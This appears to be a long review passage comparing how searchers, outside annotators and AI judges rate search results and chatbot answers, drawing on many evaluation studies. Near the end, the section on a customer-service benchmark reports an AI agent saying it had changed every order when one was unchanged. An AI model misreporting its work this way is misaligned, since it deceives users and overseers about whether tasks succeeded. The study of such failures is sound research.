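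The ranking of systems hardly changed from one set of labels to another. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. According to NIST's slides, it averaged 0.938 across the sets of labels, so about 97% of pairs stayed in the same order. In later slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees notes that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor and that only comparisons between systems are reliable.

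Searchers and outside assessors can disagree on individual labels and still rank systems in the same order, because each system's score is an average over many documents and queries, and a given judge's labels are used to score all the systems. In the invented example below, searchers like system A's results better than system B's. One outside assessor is too strict and rejects a third of the results that searchers accept. Another is careless and gets one label in five wrong at random.

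| Share of results labelled relevant | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 60% | 50% |
| Strict outsider | 40% | 33% |
| Careless outsider | 56% | 50% |

All three rank A first, but random errors shrink the gap between the systems, here from ten points to six, so telling them apart takes more labels. The same effect raised the number of outside assessors Google would have needed.

When outsiders' errors favour one system, they can rank two systems differently from searchers. Suppose one query in five is the name of a website that the searcher wants to visit. System C returns the site itself, while system D returns articles about it. For these queries, searchers accept 90% of C's results and 20% of D's. Outsiders think the searcher wants to read about the site, so they accept 30% of C's and 80% of D's. On all other queries, both groups accept 50% of C's results and 55% of D's.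 Overall, searchers accept 58% of C's results and 48% of D's. Outsiders accept 46% and 60%, so they choose the wrong system, and more labels from the same outsiders wouldn't change that.

Voorhees's result therefore shows that the assessors' disagreements didn't consistently favour particular systems, but not that a secondary assessor's labels were right about what the searcher wanted. The outside assessors also had an easier job than usual, because TREC topics come with a written statement of what counts as relevant, and the primary assessors had made up their topics for the collection instead of bringing needs of their own.

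The result is more reassuring for a company choosing between two systems than for one training a reward model. If outside assessors regularly make a mistake about a particular kind of request, the reward model will learn it, even if the mistake is too rare overall to change which system ranks first.

### When rankings do move

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three kinds of judge in *Relevance assessment*. Gold judges were task experts who had created the topics, silver judges were task experts who hadn't, and bronze judges were neither experts nor topic creators. Agreement between the groups was low, and changing the judges made small but consistent differences to systems' scores and rankings. Gold judges agreed more with silver than with bronze, so expertise seems to have made up for some of what the silver judges didn't know about the topics.

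The way a task is set up can also give judges a shared bias. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, collected eight independent labels for each of 32,375 pairs of a topic and a document. Half the labels came from assessors who saw the documents in random order. The other half came from assessors who first saw the documents that many systems had ranked highly, and who tended to favour them. Labels collected with the same ordering produced similar system rankings, but rankings from the two orderings could differ considerably more. Comparing rankings only within one ordering would not have revealed the bias.

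Rankings may also be less stable when there are few topics. In the *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which covers searching in one language for documents in another, a second assessor relabelled 28 combinations of topic and language. Kendall's tau between the system rankings from the two sets of labels stayed above 0.62 on three quality measures but only above 0.50 on two others. At 0.50, one pair of systems in four changes order, though some of that would be random variation from using so few topics.

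Parry and colleagues had eight search researchers relabel a 2019 TREC collection, two to a topic. Its 43 queries come from Bing's logs and have no written explanation, so neither the original assessors nor the new ones knew what the searchers had meant. Some of the researchers imagined quite different searchers. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one researcher pictured somebody who wanted to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. Another pictured somebody with medical knowledge who only needed the link between the two conditions, and rejected nearly every document. Agreement on this query was close to chance (kappa 0.06).

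Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was still 0.897. But some systems built on large language models changed rank much more than the others, and some runs that used GPT-4o fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that systems tuned on a popular collection can start to fit its original assessors' reading of the queries. A ranking can then look stable overall but be misleading about the newest systems, which a developer may most want to compare.

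### Outsiders with a full description

In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (2016), Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues gave outside assessors much more information than a short query. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each brought two real search tasks and wrote down what they wanted, why, and what would make a page relevant, in about 86 words on average. For 16 of the tasks, the owner and five other participants judged the same 15 web pages.

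The outsiders gave the same label as the owner 79% of the time. They agreed more on tasks with a single clear answer (84%) than on open-ended ones (75%). The overlap was 0.61, well above the roughly 0.4 in Voorhees's data. Kappa was 0.545 among all six judges and 0.526 among the five outsiders alone, so outsiders agreed with the owner about as well as they agreed with each other.

Outsiders found the work harder. On average they rated their knowledge of the topic at 2.1 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for owners. They also took about 28% longer per word than owners and reopened the description about three times as often. But outsiders who knew more about a topic, or were more interested in it, didn't agree with its owner any more than other outsiders did. This counts against the idea that the owner's main advantage is expertise, at least when the need is written down and the pages are for general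 readers.

A majority vote of all five outsiders matched the owner 79% of the time, no better than the outsiders did individually. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have matched about 93% of the time. But the outsiders mostly disagreed with the owner on the same pages, so extra votes couldn't correct the errors.

The owner may not have been right about all of those pages. Some owners took into account whether a page told them anything new, which an outsider couldn't know. Others weren't sure whether to follow the description they had written or judge by what they wanted. Owners may also have been inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

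The evidence suggests that much of the owner's advantage is information the owner can write down. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove, partly because the owner may not know exactly where it comes from.

### Microsoft's labellers and GPT-4

At Bing, Thomas and colleagues used real searchers' labels to test several kinds of outside assessor. The searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs where the searcher preferred one result to the other. Assessors were accurate if they gave the preferred result the higher score.

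| | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One twentieth |

The percentages are relative, and Thomas and colleagues don't give the underlying accuracy rates. The best crowd workers were specially trained and closely supervised, and the employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality. Outsiders clearly differ a lot in how well they predict what a searcher will like, even though none of them has access to the searcher's mind. Typical crowd workers must have judged much less accurately than the information in front of them allowed, and training or a better judge closed some of that gap.

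GPT-4 had an advantage because Microsoft had chosen its instructions for how well they reproduced searchers' labels. In a separate test on TREC topics, 42 paraphrases of the same instructions gave kappas between 0.50 and 0.72, and it wasn't obvious from reading them which would do best. When Thomas and colleagues chose the best paraphrase on half of the data, it beat the original wording on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits, so its advantage wasn't just luck. But they needed trustworthy labels to choose it. In Microsoft's comparison, searchers' labels helped the company get GPT-4 to label results more as searchers do, and GPT-4 could then cheaply label far more results than searchers ever would.

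Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels and changed nothing else. Thomas and colleagues say this produced about six months' worth of improvement in relevance.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the searcher's judgment of a page, which can be wrong. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that distracting captions or unreliable results can sway searchers, and Microsoft staff sometimes review the searchers' labels. Many of the searchers were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal work, although some feedback came from the general public.

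Other researchers are more cautious about using AI judges. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes evidence that AI labels don't align strongly with human labels for the best-performing systems, where small differences matter most. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) reports a continuing dispute over whether AI labels are reliable enough to replace human judgments entirely.

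Bing's data included the searchers' descriptions of what they wanted, along with details such as their location and the date. Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary log queries, which have no such descriptions. They call theirs an easy case in some ways, because the model had learned from web pages and was judging web pages, on topics that didn't require personal or private information. Answering the tenant's question about the lease does require such information.

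## Chatbot users compared with outside annotators and AI judges

Researchers have also compared chatbot users with outsiders by asking both to judge the same conversation. The outsiders saw only the transcript.

### Ratings from the transcript

Svikhnushina and Pu had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rate each of the 1,920 conversations in which paid participants had acted out an emotional situation with a chatbot. The workers answered the same questions as the participants. For individual conversations, the rank correlation between the workers' ratings and the participants' was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings of the same transcripts and the participants' was 0.58.

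The outsiders barely agreed with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, even after Svikhnushina and Pu had rejected a quarter of the submitted work. Ratings this inconsistent can't closely match anyone's opinion, so part of the gap between outsiders and participants was probably noise.

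Averaging each chatbot's ratings removes much of that noise. Pearson's correlation between the average scores, which measures how close they come to a straight line, was 0.97 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4. The rank correlation between the same averages was lower, at 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for people, and the result for people wasn't statistically significant. The high Pearson correlations alone therefore don't establish that chatbot rankings are as stable as the system rankings in search research.

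One very bad chatbot can produce a high Pearson correlation alongside a low rank correlation. Suppose users give four chatbots average scores of 1.0, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, and outsiders give them 1.2, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4. Both groups score the first chatbot far below the rest, so Pearson's correlation is 0.97. But the outsiders reverse the order of the other three, so the rank correlation is only 0.20. Something similar may have happened in the real data, because the outsiders' ratings separated only one chatbot clearly from the rest. The participants' ratings also differed between happy and unhappy situations by an amount that depended on the chatbot, and the outsiders' ratings did not show this pattern.

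The chatbots dated from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the participants weren't using them to meet a real need. Developers today often compare two versions of an assistant that are close in quality, and outsiders who can only spot the worst system would help little with that.

### Agreement among outsiders without agreement with the user

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 university students and staff put their own questions to a simulated AI search assistant over 45 days, starting in November 2021. Because the systems of the time weren't good enough, 25 other people played the assistant, looking things up online and typing the replies. The users rated each reply and each whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, then rated conversations while trying to put themselves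 in the user's place.

When all three outsiders gave a conversation the same grade, the user had given that grade 62% of the time. When only two outsiders agreed, the user's grade matched theirs 48% of the time and the third outsider's 37% of the time. Much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Treating those two grades as one raised the user's agreement with unanimous outsiders from 62% to 91%, and with a majority of two from 48% to 68%.

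Chu and colleagues then tested whether outsiders could get closer to the user by taking more care. Annotators who had disagreed first reconsidered their grades alone, then saw each other's grades, and finally met to discuss the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from −0.13 to 0.96. But the share of conversations on which their combined grade matched the user's rose only from 33% to 35%. (These figures probably cover just the harder conversations, since the match with users was better than that in the wider data.)

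The discussions didn't help the annotators rank conversations either. When the same user had rated two conversations differently, the annotators' original grades matched the user's ranking 71% or 77% of the time, depending on how Chu and colleagues combined the votes. After the discussions, the figures were 71% and 72%.

A developer who judged the quality of this data by inter-rater agreement would have thought it almost perfect. The annotators agreed with one another on how to read each conversation, but their reading often differed from the user's.

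Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user's rating and the outsiders' differed by at least two grades. In 29 of them, the user had given the lower rating. The most common complaint, in eight cases, was that replies were too short to be useful, while three users found them too long. Two users were annoyed at having to wait, which matters less to someone reading the finished transcript. Eight other users gave no reason.

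So these users weren't simply easier to please than outsiders. But the replies they judged came from people who had looked things up for them, not from a model trained to win approval, so the result is weak evidence about how users respond to flattery.

Having outsiders rate individual replies didn't make up for their lack of information. When Chu and colleagues used these ratings to predict which of two conversations a user had preferred, their best model was right 70% of the time, compared with 88% when they used the users' own ratings of the replies.

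### What a text gives away

Emotions are a useful test of how much an outsider can work out from a text, because the author may feel something the words don't express. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who marked each of their own posts as "neutral" or with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27. Six outsiders then tried to identify the author's emotions in each post. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

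Li and colleagues scored the outsiders with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the emotions they named that the author had marked) with recall (the share of the author's marked emotions that they named). Outsiders with a similar background to the author scored 0.32 and the others 0.28, a significant difference, but even the better group missed about 70% of what authors had marked.

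The results followed the pattern that the information limit predicts. Outsiders did best when authors put the feeling into words, as in posts marked with joy that used the word "happy" and posts marked with gratitude that said "thank you". They did much worse with a post whose author introduced a pet dove called Toki and marked the feelings as love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other hard cases were replies from Reddit discussions that the outsiders couldn't see.

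The tenant's request, "How do I get out of my lease early?", is more like the post about the dove. It doesn't show whether the tenant is angry, frightened or just organised, and the kind of answer the tenant wants might depend on which.

### Why AI judges often beat human outsiders

Li and colleagues also gave the posts to five AI models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combined their answers by majority vote. The models scored 0.40, better than either group of people. They found more of the author's emotions (recall was 0.50, against 0.29 and 0.24 for the two groups), but were right about the emotions they named only about as often as people were (precision was 0.38). Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their scores by a statistically significant but very small amount.

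GPT-4's lead in the chatbot experiment may have a similarly modest explanation. Svikhnushina and Pu gave it detailed instructions from their earlier work, designed to approximate participants' ratings. Boredom also doesn't affect a model's ratings partway through a batch of transcripts. If much of the human outsiders' error was noise, a more consistent judge could do better without knowing more about the participant.

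An AI judge can have a good deal of information about the user if a developer supplies it. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested this with MyScholarQA, a system that writes personalized research reports. It infers a profile of the reader from papers they choose, suggests ways to adapt the report, and then writes it.

Balepur and colleagues first tested MyScholarQA offline in the usual way, with made-up researchers and an AI judge. It did well on citation accuracy, coverage of what a good answer needed and several other measures. The AI judge preferred suggestions adapted to the made-up researcher over general ones at least 91% of the time. But in a small pilot, five real users liked the two kinds of suggestion about equally often.

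For the main study, 21 computer science researchers each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute interview. They were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and parts of reports they judged. Their complaints about the rest included nine common flaws that the offline tests had missed.

| What they judged | Flaw | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Used terms or details that didn't fit their field | 27.6% |
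| | Applied something true of a few papers to all their work | 17.9% |
| | Presented a habit of the whole field as their own | 12.8% |
| | Drew a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Would have narrowed the report too much | 43.8% |
| | Strayed from the purpose of the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Was too vague | 38.0% |
| | Presented the material in an unwanted form | 25.3% |
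| | Ignored part of what they had asked for | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could predict these complaints. They gave four models the context that the user had seen, along with a definition of the flaw and six worked examples. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that. Similarly, in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge often failed to recognise a fix that the user had asked for.

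The models probably lacked some information that only the researchers had, such as what level of detail would be too vague for their purposes or which narrower topic they would regret leaving out. But anyone who compares the suggestion with the report should be able to see that a request was ignored, so the models may also have made poor use of the information they had. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt, or a judge trained on more data, might do better, and they tested only one system. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a simple substitute for these users than against every possible substitute.

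### When users disagree with each other

AI judges usually give one answer where people would give several. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 complete 90 tasks involving private information, such as drafting an email from a set of messages. Ninety-four people in the United States each rated five responses for helpfulness and for how well they protected privacy, and every response received at least five ratings.

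Most ratings were favourable, but people often disagreed about the same response (alpha 0.36). For one response in five, at least two people chose opposite ends of the scale when asked whether they would use it. One response put a temporary password in an email, which two people thought was acceptable and others did not.

Five AI judges agreed with each other much more (alpha 0.78), and each was even more consistent when asked again. But the rank correlation between each judge's ratings and the people's average ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, so consistency was again a poor guide to how well the judges matched people's opinions.

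The comparison is a little unfair to the AI judges, because an average of five people who disagree is itself noisy. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of five:

5 × 0.36 / (1 + 4 × 0.36) ≈ 0.74

Even a judge who knew exactly what the whole population thought would then have a correlation of only about 0.86 (√0.74) with the averages that Wu and colleagues used. The best AI judge's correlation of 0.68 was therefore closer to the achievable maximum than it appears, while the worst judge's was still far from it.

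The people in this experiment were outsiders to the task because they hadn't made the requests, but they were still the authorities on their own privacy preferences, which differed. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared 13 models with 677 people. It similarly distinguishes a general notion of privacy, which AI judges showed some promise of capturing, from individual people's opinions, which can be very different.

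### Giving outside judges the missing context

If outsiders do badly because they have to guess what the asker wants, a developer could give them that information. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Contextualized Evaluations*, using requests from well-known language model evaluation datasets. Three AI models all judged that 1,881 of the 3,580 requests needed more context for a good answer.

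For each of these requests, the researchers had models write follow-up questions and choose answers to them. The request "Is coffee good for you?" might come with the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". People who checked a sample considered about 76% of its follow-up questions important.

Judges then compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions: neither the models nor the judges had the context, only the judges had it, or both had it. For each pair in each condition, three people judged the answers to each of 100 requests, and five AI judges made the same comparisons for the full set.

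Agreement rose in every case when judges saw the context. When people judged answers written without the context, agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the pair of models, and none of these gains was statistically significant. With AI judges, it rose by 8 to 11 points, and all three gains were significant.

Agreement here means the share of judges who chose the most popular verdict. It started low, at between 66% and 71% for people without context. Three judges voting at random, choosing each answer 45% of the time and declaring a tie 10% of the time, would score about 69%. People who had to guess the context may therefore have agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

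Context helped much more when it gave judges something definite to check. On requests where one answer met more of the stated needs than the other, people agreed 79% to 82% of the time. Judges who saw the context also cited content more often as a reason for their choice, and cited style, length and other surface features less often.

The effect on which model won was less straightforward. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests won by the first model in the pair, then the percentage won by the second. The rest were ties.

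| Pair | Judges | No context | Only judges had context | Models and judges had context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

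When only the judges had context, the human judges' favourite stayed the same in all three pairs. It changed in two pairs when the models had the context too, but the judges were then comparing different answers. Those reversals show that some models use context better than others, but they aren't evidence that the earlier judges chose wrongly. Unlike the human judges, AI judges changed their favourite in two pairs after seeing context for the same answers, and they broke a near-tie in the third. The human results come from at most 100 requests per pair, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

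Malaviya and colleagues' study included no real askers, so it could measure only whether judges agreed with each other. Such agreement doesn't show that judges are close to the user, since Chu and colleagues' annotators reached near-perfect agreement without getting much closer. The Sheffield experiment with web pages, where outsiders read the searcher's own description, is still the better evidence that context brings outsiders closer to the asker.

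### Getting askers to say what they want

Having others judge an answer against the asker's stated intent depends on the asker stating what matters, and people don't always act on what they say they want. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tested whether AI models could predict people's privacy decisions, reports that their stated attitudes to privacy weren't always the best predictor of what they did. A tenant might write that cost matters most and then reject the cheapest option because it means ringing the landlord.

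An assistant that asks the user questions may ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), Li, Cao and colleagues had an AI model play 44 invented people who asked other AI models to do tasks in a web browser, such as ordering food or hiring a freelancer. The simulated users often left out requirements from the original task, but only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about something the user had omitted. Neither showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile nor making it ask a question was enough to recover the lost performance.

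Balepur and colleagues found it more promising to let users choose from a list of suggested changes to the report. Users in the interviews liked this, and one said that it let them "do what I cannot express in a perfect way". The users they surveyed disliked follow-up questions, because they had to explain their needs again for each request. People choosing from a list only have to recognise what they want, though they are limited to the options the system offers.

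A list of requirements may not cover everything the asker wants. When the models in PersonaCUABench met every requirement of the original task, the simulated askers gave the top satisfaction rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the request used the original instructions and no invented person. An AI model gave these ratings, so real people might be easier or harder to satisfy.

In the lease example, a housing lawyer could reject many unsuitable answers if a note said that the flat is in Scotland, that the tenant has to leave by March and that they would pay a month's rent. The lawyer still wouldn't know whether the tenant could face negotiating with someone they had argued with all winter, unless the tenant thought to mention it.

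### Which judge is right

A gap between two judges doesn't show which of them is wrong, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Suppose that an answer has a true quality Q, and that the user U and the outsider O each make independent errors about it. In a simple linear model, their ratings are then correlated by:

r(U, O) = r(U, Q) × r(O, Q)

The correlation of 0.32 between participants' and outsiders' ratings could mean that participants' ratings correlated with true quality at 0.9 and outsiders' at about 0.36, but it could equally mean the reverse. Svikhnushina and Pu treat the participants' ratings as the standard, which is reasonable for a chatbot meant to make its user feel understood, but their data couldn't have shown that the standard was wrong.

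A third judge, A, whose errors were also independent would make it possible to estimate how accurate the user was:

r(U, Q)² = r(U, O) × r(U, A) / r(O, A)

GPT-4 is a poor third measure because it reads the same transcript as the human outsiders and is likely to misread some of the same things. Their shared mistakes would raise r(O, A) and make the user look less accurate than the user really was. A useful third measure would have to come from outside the transcript, such as an expert's check of the facts or a record of what happened afterwards.

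Some disagreements can be settled from the dialogue. In one PersonaCUABench task, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before sending a job offer. The model stopped before sending it, so the automatic check recorded a failure. The simulated user rated the result five out of five. The dialogue shows that the user had asked for the stop, so the recorded failure did not reflect what this user wanted. Stops of this kind made up 11.2% of the cases in which a model lost points.

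In other cases the user makes the mistake. MyScholarQA highlighted the parts of a report that carried out each change the user had chosen. When it highlighted nothing for a change, some of Balepur and colleagues' participants assumed that the report didn't contain the material, although the highlighting could have been at fault. An outsider who read the whole report could have corrected them.

Disagreements about emotion are harder to settle because nobody else can check what the writer felt. Many of the posts outsiders did worst on used emotional language, but their writers had marked them "neutral". Li and colleagues suggest that a post's wording may not reflect what its writer feels. They also suspect that some writers labeled their posts carelessly, but they kept those labels in the data because they had no way to identify them.

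If a tenant rates the answer about the boiler five out of five and an annotator rates it two, the annotator may have missed how badly the tenant needs to leave, or the tenant may have enjoyed being told that they owe nothing. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and only someone who knew the law could say whether the landlord had broken the lease.

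## Experiments on whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one

To find out whether people are right about the answers they like, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, a doctor's assessment or a database that shows whether an order changed. Several experiments since 2024 have compared people's verdicts with such measures, and the verdicts were often poor guides to quality.

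Most participants in these experiments judged answers to questions that researchers or strangers had chosen, rather than their own. The results therefore show how well an ordinary reader spots errors, and only indirectly how well an asker does. An asker may know more about the subject than an ordinary reader and have more reason to check the answer, but may also want it to be true.

### Reading an answer for signs of error

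*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation that its answer is wrong. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered questions from a multiple-choice exam set, and a version of GPT-4o answered questions from a trivia quiz. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

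The measure was AUC, the chance that someone gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. A developer could therefore have identified doubtful answers much better than a reader could.

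In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the difference wasn't meaningful.

People paid attention to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, the one they chose instead was correct 33% of the time, while the model's had been correct 39% of the time.

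Participants could do little to check the answers, because most had no expertise in the exam subjects and the researchers told those who saw trivia questions not to look anything up. Someone using an AI at home can look answers up, but the experiment can't show how often people do.

Medical answers are harder to judge, because looking something up may not settle the question. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that people had posted and doctors had answered on HealthTap. Four physicians assessed each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then showed 300 people without medical training a selection of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers.

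In the first of three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate AI answers. Their average confidence was just under 4 out of 5, whether they guessed correctly or not. In later experiments, people rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the advice.

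That last result is less damning than it sounds. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so the group included answers that were only doubtful. The doctors' answers were real forum replies, some of them terse, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI answers. People also rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, so they may have noticed some of the difference in accuracy. Still, people said they would follow doubtful medical advice, which makes them a poor safeguard against it.

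### Citations and askers' votes

Citations should make an answer easier to verify, because the asker can open the page and see whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affect people's votes on answers to their own questions. Visitors to their site typed in a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

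The researchers fitted the formula used for reward models to the votes, adding terms for features such as length and number of citations. For about 800 conversations, they also had an AI system check whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 |
| Length, when the asker wanted to look up a fact | 0.16 |
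| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Citations that supported the claim | 0.29 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Citations that contradicted the claim | Not significant |

If two answers are otherwise equal, a coefficient of 0.27 or 0.29 means that a lead of one unit on the researchers' normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Askers thus favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones.

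This is the most direct evidence that askers often don't check, but the votes don't show that askers preferred false answers, since a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. The analysis is also correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways that the formula didn't include.

Some of the votes look like sensible judgments about sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse than others, and the researchers found plausible reasons when they read some of the losing answers. In one case, a person asked about sports news, and the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date. Askers also cared less about length when they wanted a single fact.

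To check that people weren't voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the same comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the askers 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The researchers don't count the other 32% as askers' mistakes, since only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it. Some probably were mistakes, but we can't tell which from the votes.

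### Expectations and the quality of the work

An asker's opinion of a model may also depend on what they heard about it beforehand. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), each of 162 paid participants used one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, they read a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for instance, might read that it was GPT-5.

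The participants then used the model for three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and making up funny acronyms from given letters. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after the session. After each task, they reported whether it had met their expectations. GPT-5 scored the work they submitted.

The descriptions initially had the intended effect. Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they had rated its intelligence 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and those who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap without closing it. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually had, and the description made no significant difference.

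Morabito and colleagues then tested what predicted the change in each person's opinion. The figures are standardized, so 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the opinion.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the submitted work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
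| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence about working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

People thought better of a model after it exceeded their expectations, which is unsurprising because the two ratings are close to being the same opinion. The more important finding is that the quality of the work barely predicted those opinions, but the measure of quality was weak. GPT-5's scores correlated only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. If each rater's errors were independent, a correlation of 0.30 between two equally good raters would mean that each rater's scores correlated about 0.55 (√0.30) with true quality. A real correlation of 0.2 between quality and opinion would then show up as about 0.11, too small to be significant with 162 people. Noise could therefore hide a weak link between quality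 and opinion, but probably not one as strong as the link with expectations.

The experimenters also set the tasks, so participants were role-playing, and none of them needed the image or the acronyms. The best submission for each task earned $10, but participants had little reason to care whether a mediocre one was good enough. People who need to send a job application might pay closer attention to whether it is any good. Participants also rated a model after a whole session instead of judging single answers.

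Morabito and colleagues argue that the same problem affects public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. But Search Arena and similar sites hide the models' names until people have voted, so a model's reputation can sway a vote only if the user recognizes its style. Reputation can more easily sway a thumbs-up inside an ordinary chatbot, because the user knows which product they are using and has probably seen it advertised.

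### Pleasant conversations that failed

Companies increasingly want AI agents to carry out tasks, such as changing an order. Company records can show whether the agent succeeded, but the result may not be visible in the chat. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared people's ratings of such conversations with the recorded results. AI models played customers in assigned roles, and AI agents acted as customer service for an online shop or an airline. An automatic check, based mostly on the resulting database, determined whether the agent had done what the customer wanted.

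Three people who hadn't made the requests rated 150 of the conversations, seeing only the text that a customer would see. They were satisfied with 40 conversations, giving them at least 5 out of 7, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of these (57.5%). It had failed in 57.3% of all 150, so the raters' satisfaction was almost no help in predicting whether the task had succeeded. With only 40 conversations, the true failure rate when raters were satisfied could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. But across all 150, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which makes a strong positive link very unlikely.

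In one conversation, the customer wanted to change every pending T-shirt order to a purple V-neck in size small. The agent reported that it had made the changes, and the panel gave it 5.5 on average, but one order was unchanged. In another test, the researchers cut an agent off after a few steps, so it never finished a task. The panel still gave it 4.6 on average, more than it gave three fully working versions of the same agent that completed about two-thirds of their tasks.

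The instructions partly explain this result. The panel was told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. The raters followed these instructions consistently (alpha 0.79). But they also rated how helpful the agent seemed and whether they would return, and neither rating tracked success. They would have struggled to judge success from the chat, because a false report that an order has changed looks the same there as a true one.

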